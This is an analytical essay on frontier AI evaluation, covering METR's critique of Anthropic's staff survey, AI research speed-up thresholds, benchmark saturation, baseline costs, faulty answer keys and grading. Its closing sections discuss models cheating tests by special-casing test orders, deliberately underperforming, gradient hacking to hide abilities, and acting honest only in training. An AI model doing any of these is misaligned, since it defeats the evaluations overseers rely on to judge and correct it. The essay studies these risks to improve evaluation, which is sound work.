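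METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) then examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whose section on automated research relied on the same survey. The review's most damaging criticism is that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had believed there was a 45% chance that the model would soon replace a junior researcher, the survey would still have recorded a unanimous no. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

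The survey's wording also pointed respondents towards an answer. The title named the safety level at stake, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but following up only on those answers can remove some and cannot add any, so it tends to lower their number.

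Even "0 out of 16" was wrong, because one of the five never directly answered the question and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR (2026) raised this as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, up to 17% of the wider staff could still have said yes, at 95% confidence.

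METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. An evaluator who needs months of public use to become confident can confirm that a release was safe only afterwards, which is too late to help the developer decide whether to release the model.

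Anthropic had better evidence than the survey. Its staff had looked at how colleagues used Claude and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This kind of evidence could rule out a dangerous capability, because the model failed at the job itself. However, the system card describes it in only a few sentences and doesn't include the number of tasks or how staff chose them. In correspondence, METR saw examples of the model's mistakes and found them meaningful, but it still needed outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

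Tests were also reaching their limits in biology and cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic also declared its cybersecurity tests saturated, citing scores of nearly 100% on one benchmark and 66% on another. A score of 66% isn't close to the maximum, so "saturated" here seems to mean that Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out dangerous capabilities.

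### Decisions about later models

The easiest later cases were models that weren't the developer's best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, says that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, likewise compares that model with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. If a stronger model lacks a dangerous ability, a weaker one probably does too. But this argument depends on the assessment of the strongest model, and developers who rely on it can miss abilities at which a weaker model is unusually good.

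For its strongest models, Anthropic now looks at how fast its own research is progressing. Its revised policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which the company treats as doubling the rate of progress. To estimate that rate, it combines many benchmark scores into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares how quickly the index has risen since October 2025 with how quickly it rose before.

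The estimates have been approaching the threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

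Days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and decided that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic's estimate was 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi), Mowshowitz objects that nobody can rule out a value of 2 from those numbers, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the trend came out at 2 or higher. He is right about the statistics, because ruling out 2 would require the top of the interval to be below 2, and only Anthropic's best guess was.

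Anthropic could reply that its claim was about the speed-up caused by using the model, and that some of the acceleration has other causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Applying that share to the part of METR's estimate above 1 gives a speed-up of about 1.7, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. The best guess is lower, but the interval still includes 2.

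METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely to be able to automate all of Anthropic's AI research, but said it was uncertain about this. The early version was better at AI research than the released model, so the judgement should apply at least as well to the released model. The findings that Mowshowitz quotes include no new time horizon. They show that the model did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and solved most of an internal benchmark of research projects, each worth about a month of academic work. It also nearly saturated another long task, of which earlier models had solved half to three quarters.

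The day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its stock-market listing to say that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company observes or expects a certain degree of acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had already concluded from its report that the threshold had been crossed.

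OpenAI made the corresponding declaration when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, rating the model "High" for self-improvement capability and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting this. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the evaluations used to assess High capability from others that it lists only as information. OpenAI no longer needs to rule out the High level for Astra, but it does need grounds for believing that the model falls short of the next one.

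Mowshowitz also asks what biology or cybersecurity results would have changed Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5.2. The same question applies to the Opus 4.6 survey, for which the company had set no rule-out threshold in advance. Without a threshold, a developer may approve a long series of models, each of which looks only slightly more capable than the last, without ever deciding what level of capability would be too dangerous.

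### Surveys, forecasts, speed-up and outside review

Staff surveys are quick, and the people who answer know the work well, but they seem bad at judging how much AI helps them. A controlled trial with programmers had already made METR sceptical of such answers. At Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both could be true, because one person's faster work may have to wait for computing time or someone else's decision. But METR regarded the surveys as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

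The Opus 4.6 survey may have erred in the opposite direction, because its framing encouraged staff to understate what the model could do. Better questions and a larger sample would fix some of this. But staff still wouldn't know what a model could do with better tools than anyone had tried, and ruling out a dangerous capability requires accounting for that.

Recent forecasts on this subject have been poor, even those by people who follow it closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's filing shows that a forecast of danger can still justify early precautions. Forecasts are weaker evidence of safety, because forecasters who underestimate progress will also underestimate the danger.

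Measuring research speed-up comes closer to what Anthropic is worried about than testing any single model does. However, the measure is built from benchmark scores, mostly on tasks with easily verified answers, so it may exaggerate progress on the rest of research. It also depends on the period chosen for comparison, and METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Including unreleased models changes the result too, and made METR's figure higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card. Finally, the measure is retrospective. Anthropic told investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, and might do so again.

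Outside review addresses a different weakness, which is that the developer is judging its own model. METR found errors in Anthropic's survey that readers of the system card could not have found, because the questionnaire wasn't public. Reviewers can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, with a few noted exceptions, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions.

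Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's November report and, according to METR, took out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but removing the details leaves the public relying on METR's judgement where it would normally rely on evidence.

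METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Under the agreement for METR's review of the February risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and it removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Developers can also choose not to have a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one but had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

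Reviews are slow as well. METR began its official review of the February risk report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when it had to explain that its conclusions did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Testing before release is faster. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its public release. But early testers face the same shortage of hard tests as the developer.

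### Will any current benchmark still work in mid-2027?

Early in 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity predicted that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The prediction assumes that AI keeps improving at its current rate. It also assumes that harder tests cost more and take longer to build, so models may saturate some of them before they are finished.

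"No benchmark" is a strong claim, because a single test that models still fail could refute it for at least one danger. In November, models still failed some tests. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos 5.2 had essentially saturated ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, but not CyScenarioBench, another cybersecurity test. On ExploitGym it solved 341 of 869 tasks, though some of the rest have no solution. Low scores like these help rule out a danger only if an attacker would need to do better to cause serious harm, and many real attacks don't require the hardest techniques. The prediction could therefore come true while many benchmarks are still unsaturated.

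One suggestion in the discussion that followed was to test models on unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics. Several models can try a new batch on the day it comes out, before any solution can leak into training data. This would help compare models, but it would be a poor way to rule out danger. Someone can build a weapon or break into a bank without being able to settle an open question, so a model's failure on these problems is little evidence that it is safe.

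Other readers proposed simulated businesses or games with no maximum score, but someone would still have to decide above which score a model counts as dangerous. Another proposal was to try models on real work that needs doing anyway. Anthropic's staff did something similar when they noted research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. Of all the suggestions, testing on real work is the most clearly connected to the capability in question.

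The METR researcher also pointed out that the search for upper bounds assumes that models are not yet dangerous. If a model does have a dangerous ability, no accurate test will rule it out, however hard the test is. By late November 2026, OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra in its Critical category for cybersecurity, and Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. Each company now has to show that its safeguards for that capability are good enough.

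## What a harder test costs and how its answer key fails

Replacing a saturated capability test requires choosing and writing new tasks, getting skilled people to attempt them, checking the answer key, deciding how to grade a model's work, and keeping all of it up to date. Harder tasks make each step more expensive. They also make mistakes in the key harder to notice, because fewer people can check it.

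### Choosing and writing the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, which covers 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experts supplied tasks from their own jobs, and reviewers checked them in several rounds. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, chose its tasks differently for GDPx, released on 2 November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that most early AI revenue will come from fields where the best models quickly earn back their cost. They therefore cover eleven such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. That is a sensible way to follow the strongest models, but a GDPx score doesn't measure how much ordinary office work a model could do.

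Writing the tasks has also become more work. A GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs, according to an account of the GDPx launch by the business site Under30CEO. In GDPx's finance example, a fund is buying a majority stake in a snack company, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. The task's writer has to make sure the files contradict each other only where intended.

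The writer also has to know what a good answer would include. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests tax work with 50 simulated environments and 1,789 files. In one case, a client called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027 and could lose the tax break if she sold after that. The agent would have received full marks under a key that covered only Anna's question.

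Kan and colleagues say a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time needs experts to make sure it is hard for the right reasons. A missing file or an impossible instruction would also produce a low score.

### Human baselines, in money and in months

A human baseline is a record of how skilled people perform on the same tasks. It shows that the tasks can be done and how long they take, and a time horizon can't be calculated without those times. The METR researcher who predicted that current benchmarks would soon be unable to rule out danger also estimated what a new set of baselines would cost. For 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each task:

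$$50 \times 32 \times 2 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

The researcher thought this could easily cost more than a million dollars, or about $310 an hour and $20,000 a task. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, surprised many academics in 2024 by costing around $100,000. The million dollars covers only the baselines, not writing the tasks or checking the key, and assumes that every attempt is usable. If a quarter of the attempts were unusable, the builders would need almost 4,300 hours to get the same number of usable ones.

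Ten specialists working full time would need eight weeks to complete 3,200 hours of work, but people with these skills usually have jobs. If they could spare only one day a week, it would take 40 weeks. Paying for more specialists would shorten the schedule only up to a point, because nobody can attempt a task until someone has written it, and if the attempt reveals a fault, the task goes back to its writer.

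Models keep improving while a test is being built, so the test can be easier for them by release than its builders planned. Suppose the best model has a 12-hour time horizon when the builders start, the horizon doubles every four months and the test takes eight months to build. On the flat curve from the previous section, with a slope of 0.46, the best model would solve 34% of the 32-hour tasks at the start, 57% at release and 84% a year after release.

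Scores on a new test can rise quickly after release, as they did on GDPx. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November, less than four weeks later. That is still a low score.

### When the answer key is wrong

If 10% of a test's answer keys rejected every correct answer, a perfect model would score 90%. The table uses this invented error rate to show how much faulty keys affect the scores of models of different ability, assuming the faults are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks.

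| Tasks the model really solves | Its score | Share of its recorded failures that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

The faulty keys have little effect on the weakest model's results, but they account for nearly all the recorded failures of the model that solves 99% of the tasks. Anyone studying those failures to find that model's weaknesses would mostly be studying errors in the answer keys. A score of 95% on this test would be more suspicious than a score of 90%, because a model could reach it only by giving some of the wrong answers in the faulty keys, and it would most likely have learned those answers in training.

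Builders can increase the share of tasks with faulty answer keys by keeping only the tasks that models fail. For example, if 50 of 1,000 draft tasks have faulty keys, a strong model might solve 90% of the 950 sound tasks but be marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. Keeping only its failures would leave 95 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5% to 34%.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked where flaws were most likely. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed, and the 362 problems outside the audit may include more.

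If those 82 tests rejected every correct solution, a model that repaired every bug properly would score no more than 83.6%. In practice, a flawed test may accept some correct solutions and reject others, for instance because it requires a function name that isn't in the bug report. A model that had memorized the original fix could supply that name. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

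Faulty answer keys are especially problematic when a test is used to rule out a capability. Claude Opus 4.6 missed Anthropic's passing mark on 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified by little more than one problem, so two faulty tests among them would have been enough to turn a pass into a failure. Anthropic had removed problems it considered unusable, so OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't necessarily apply to those 45.

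SWE-bench Pro is a newer, harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks, or around 220, were broken. This estimate covers the whole public set, so it is more comparable with the 16.4% minimum for SWE-bench Verified than with the 59.4% figure. The harder benchmark may well have the worse answer key, although the true share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified could be higher than 16.4%.

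Specialists prepared the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with unusual care, but when Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, easy and hard alike. An error can be in a question's wording as well as in its answer, so this figure doesn't mean that the old version marked 42% of correct answers as wrong.

Many errors survive until after release because checking a hard key takes nearly as much expertise as writing it, and the few people who can do it are expensive. The benchmark's maker pays for the checking, while most of the benefit goes to others who use the scores. Strong models also help to find errors, since a fault becomes noticeable when several of them give the same answer and it differs from the key. Audits therefore tend to come late, when the benchmark is near the end of its useful life.

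### Grading work that has no single answer

Professional work usually has no single right answer for a script to check. SemiAnalysis points out, according to Under30CEO, that human experts grading a subset of GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. To get a feel for that figure, suppose that each judgement is a choice between two options, that one is always right and that graders make mistakes independently and equally often. If each grader is right with probability $p$, then

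$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71, \qquad p \approx 0.82$$

Each expert would be wrong about 18% of the time. The true error rate may be higher or lower, because some disagreements are matters of taste in which neither expert is wrong. Either way, small differences between models' scores would depend heavily on who graded them.

A detailed rubric gives graders less room to disagree, but it creates more chances for grading errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. With about 13 criteria per task, a judge model that was right 99% of the time on each criterion would pass a flawless answer only about 88% of the time ($0.99^{13}$). At 98% accuracy, it would pass a flawless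 answer about 77% of the time.

Judge models may also favour work by related models. For its largest test of office work, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same judge grades a given rubric check for every model tested.

Replacing a grader model changes the measurement. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly even though the models being graded had not improved, and the rankings stayed largely the same. An update like this is harmless to someone choosing between two models today, but it can mislead someone comparing a July score with a September one.

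Where possible, it is safer to check what a model has done than to rely on its description of its work. In AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, models complete tasks in simulated versions of office programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A script then examines the final state of the programs, and a model gets no credit if it has broken something it was supposed to leave alone. This avoids judge errors but limits the test to results that a script can check. For example, a script can confirm that an email went to the right customer but can't easily assess whether the email was tactful.

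### Keeping a test useful

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several ways of slowing saturation. Version 5, from October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. One of the nine is AutomationBench, which Artificial Analysis runs on 657 tasks that it keeps private.

Making a test private keeps its answers out of training data, though there is little evidence that this delays saturation. It also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because its problems were public, but users of a private test have to trust its owner to find the errors. A private test also becomes only partly private when someone runs it on a model through the developer's servers, because the developer receives the questions.

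Refreshing a benchmark's tasks deals with both leaked answers and lack of difficulty. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, because the new tasks were more robust and separated the leading models better. By version 5 of the index, it was using Terminal-Bench 4.0. About a month later, Kan and colleagues called Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated. They gave no score and were promoting a rival benchmark, but if they are right, Terminal-Bench 4.0 needed replacing almost immediately.

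Each refresh repeats much of the original work and makes new scores not directly comparable with old ones. If one model scored 60% on the old version and a later model scores 50% on the new one, the later model may still be better, but nobody can tell unless some models have been run on both. Keeping only the hardest part of an existing test takes less work. The index does this with CritPt, a set of science problems, using 40 of the 70. The risk, as in the example of the 1,000 drafts, is that filtering for difficulty also concentrates the questions with faulty answer keys.

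AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, tests whether models can do long pieces of work in a simulated workplace. Its 91 tasks belong to four business projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files in total. These tasks can reveal mistakes that short questions can't, such as missing an important email. They are also much closer to the jobs people want models to do.

Even so, they are less realistic than they look. The agent can't ask a colleague for clarification, and it does each task in AA-Briefcase separately, without its own earlier work. For later weeks, every model may receive the same set of finished documents. This is fair because one early mistake doesn't ruin all the later scores, but it leaves out one of the main difficulties of a long project, having to deal with one's own earlier mistakes.

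Unsolved problems leave AI systems the most room to improve. FrontierMath includes a set of open problems, and the First Proof project poses open math questions to several AI systems. Because no human has solved these problems, there is no answer to leak and no human baseline to pay for.

With a harder test, more of the work shifts to grading. A short answer to an exam question takes seconds to mark, but a long proof may take an expert days to check, and most attempts will be wrong. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, software can check each step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Some supposedly open problems also already have solutions in overlooked papers, so graders may credit a model with a discovery when it has done a good literature search.

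Giving several models a new batch of open problems on the same day avoids leaked solutions, but it may not distinguish between them. Nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, or even whether it has a solution, so two models of very different ability can both score zero. Open problems are suited to testing whether AI can do something no person has done, but they are a poor way to compare models.

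### Is GDPx evidence that hard tests can still be built?

GDPx is the best recent evidence for this. It launched a year after GDPval, when models were far stronger, yet the best model solved only 12% of its 206 tasks. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis used simulated work in established professions rather than unsolved science, and accepted tasks only from suppliers whose work passed its quality checks on the first attempt.

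GDPx also needed the expertise of 14 specialist companies. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the launch, says that these companies sell training data to AI developers. Even if no GDPx task ever leaks, developers may therefore be able to buy similar tasks from the same companies and train on them. SemiAnalysis plans to update the tasks every three to six months, which would help with leaked answers but not with training on similar tasks.

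Models can fail tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. GDPx counts a task in cybersecurity, biology or alignment as failed when a developer's safety filter blocks it. Tamindir reports that leaving out these three fields moved GPT-6 Astra from third place to first. Kan and colleagues reasonably say that either ranking could be correct, because a blocked model is less useful to a customer. But scores lowered by a safety filter are nearly useless for ruling out a dangerous capability.

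At first, GDPx also couldn't reliably separate the leading models. On the launch leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 12.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 was fifth with 8.5%. If the 206 tasks are treated as independent, the standard error of that gap is about 3 points, so it could easily be luck. By 26 November the first and fifth models were 8.4 points apart, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is enough to separate them. The top two, GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%, were still too close to call. These error estimates are rough because GDPx gives every field equal weight and averages three attempts at each task.

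More tasks would make the comparison more precise, but they are expensive to write and run. Tamindir gives an average cost of $51.41 per task for Opus 5.5, or about $10,600 to run the whole benchmark once with that model. SemiAnalysis also ran models in their developers' own agent software where it could, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5, so the ranking partly reflects differences in that software.

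Scores in the hardest fields are the most difficult to interpret. At launch, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir. Both fields use all-or-nothing grading by default, so a model that gets nine parts of a legal task right and one wrong gets the same score as one that does nothing. For their November update, Kan and colleagues added a second ranking with partial credit to get more information from these tasks.

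A set of broken tasks would also produce a score of zero. SemiAnalysis is aware of this risk, and Under30CEO reports that the company's quality screen flagged nearly half the tasks in another popular coding benchmark as broken. But that benchmark was a competitor's, and OpenAI's and Epoch AI's audits suggest that careful builders miss many of their own mistakes. Asking several good lawyers to attempt the legal tasks would show whether the tasks are hard or broken. Under30CEO calls the GDPx assignments "eight-hour expert tasks", but eight hours is the model's time limit, and only a human baseline would show how long an expert needs.

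## Why a capability result can be checked

The audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath came late and took a lot of expert time, but they could settle arguments. When an auditor thought an answer key was wrong, other people could check by working through the problem. Capability claims can generally be checked this way, and four conditions make that possible.

A genuine success proves that the model has the ability, and people can check the outcome without trusting the model. The test doesn't have to resemble real use, because it measures what the model can do at its best. When a model fails, evaluators can investigate by giving it better tools, more attempts or further training.

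### A single bug

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, but only when they change their address at checkout. A model receives the shop's code and a description of the complaint, and submits a repair, as in the repair test from section 1.

If the model's fix stops the double charge and breaks nothing else, the model can repair this bug, and later failures don't change that. But one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed. A model that repairs such bugs once in fifty tries would be too unreliable for everyday programming work. If failed tries have no consequences, though, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries, and an attacker looking for a way into a system may need only one success.

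Anyone can check the repair by placing an order, changing the address and looking at the bill, without relying on the model's account of its work. However, the check covers only what someone looks at. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) mentions preliminary evidence about AI agents working alone on large open-source projects. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a change right, but they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so the changes weren't ready to accept. A reviewer could establish both that the core worked and that the change wasn't ready by running and reading the code.

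The test can also be artificial. An evaluator can tell the model which file contains the bug and that this is a test, remove the time limit, and allow a hundred attempts. This help could invalidate the reporting test, but here, if the bill is now right, the model has still repaired the bug. The claim has to mention the help, because "can repair this bug when told where it is" is weaker than "can repair this bug".

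If the model fails, the record of its work may show why. For example, it may have been editing the code for the shop's program without being able to run it. The evaluator can fix that and try again. Such changes can make a large difference, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

### What further training can reveal

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular kind of task. The repair test suits this well. The model tries to fix thousands of bugs, software tests score each attempt, and training makes whatever led to passing repairs more likely.

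This training should expose a model that can repair the bugs but holds back, because poor repairs get low scores and the training pushes the model away from them. To keep hiding the ability, the model would have to interfere with the learning process, which researchers call gradient hacking. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggests in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that such gradient hacking would probably have to be quite advanced.

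Training doesn't put the same pressure on a model that only acts aligned. Suppose a developer rewards honest reports. A model that reports honestly during training but would lie elsewhere gets the same scores as a model that is honest everywhere, so training doesn't correct it. Hubinger therefore accepts behavioural tests for assessing capabilities but has a fundamental concern about using them to assess alignment.

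The argument about capabilities also has weaknesses. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives more ordinary reasons why fine-tuning might fail. One common method trains a model to imitate human demonstrations, but the model's best way of doing a task may be unlike any human's. For example, a model that is good at finding the shop's bug by simulating ten thousand orders might get worse after learning to imitate a programmer who reads the code line by line. Training may also need more examples than the evaluators have.

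Rewarding successful repairs avoids the need for demonstrations, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model can repair a certain kind of bug only once in 10,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 tries will all fail. The training then has no successes to reward, and the model looks as if it lacks the ability completely.

Training can also teach an ability rather than reveal one the model already had. If the model repairs the shop's bug only after practising on 5,000 similar bugs, it may have learned the skill from that practice. This matters little when the danger comes from people who could train the model themselves, but it matters a lot to a customer who wants to know what the model can do as sold.

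### Passes that don't prove the ability

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%. A model is very unlikely to fix a complicated bug by luck, but some bugs consist of one wrong comparison operator. Many programming languages have six such operators, so a model that has found the right line and may submit five repairs can try all five alternatives.

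Leaked answers are harder to spot. A model that saw the original fix for the shop's bug during training may reproduce it from memory. The fix still works, but it is poor evidence that the model can repair another bug. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), notes that most developers don't track or disclose whether their models trained on benchmark questions.

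A model can also cheat. It might stop the double charge by removing all delivery charges, or write code that recognises the test order and returns the expected bill. Whether evaluators count such runs as successes can change the result considerably, as METR found when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

Evaluators can limit the number of submissions, write a bug that nobody has seen before, or read the submitted code. They may still miss a subtle cheat, but whether cheating occurred is a factual question they can investigate.

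### Why failures are weaker evidence

Once evaluators have ruled out luck, leaks and cheating, the best explanation for a success is that the model has the ability. A model that has the ability may still fail because of weak elicitation, a refusal or a faulty answer key. Experiments have also found that models can deliberately underperform on tests.

A single success proves that a model can repair a particular bug, but proving that it can't would require showing that it fails under all conditions, and evaluators can only try a few. Bengio and colleagues say that performance depends so heavily on the prompt and the choice of examples that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system can't do a task.

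Even under fixed conditions, an evaluation can miss rare successes as easily as rare dishonest reports. A model that succeeds in 0.3% of attempts has a 74% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. They consider this a fundamental limit that current methods can't overcome. They are right that evaluations can't prove an upper bound. But a developer deciding whether to release a model rarely needs proof, and if a serious effort to elicit a capability fails, that is still evidence that the model lacks it.

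That evidence is stronger when the evaluators have more skill and money than the people who might misuse the model. If skilled evaluators with a large budget can't get a model to build a working attack, a criminal with less of both probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can assess certain risks of misuse if evaluators put in enough effort. They are more pessimistic about risks from AI systems acting autonomously, where there may be no human attacker whose skill and budget evaluators can try to exceed.

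A model's failure on a test can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* gives the example of a model that later uses newly released models as tools. It also warns that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers haven't noticed, and evaluators are unlikely to write tests for those.

### From passing tasks to helping people

The claim that a model passed a set of tasks is about the model. Testing whether the model makes programmers faster requires a comparison with similar people, or similar work, without the model, because that claim is about people.

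An artificial test makes an ability easier to demonstrate, but its result is a poorer guide to real effects. In a capability test, experts choose the tools and prompts that bring out the model's best performance, whereas in real use the users must choose them and may do it badly. Users may also not need the help, or may spend the time they save on checking the model's work.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex programming task. Three AI features cut the time taken by about 21%, although the confidence interval was wide. The researchers warned that the effect might not carry over to other tools or settings.

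Becker and colleagues, at METR, instead had 16 experienced developers work on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks first, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. The outcome was the relative change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

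Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects well, having worked on them for an average of five years, while the AI tools lacked much of the projects' unwritten knowledge. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

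The slowdown therefore may not apply to a new or unfamiliar project. METR (2025) regarded "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The numbers support this, since even at the favourable end of the interval AI made the work 2% slower, while the developers believed AI had made it 20% faster.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In its February follow-up, METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

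METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to about 7%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds.

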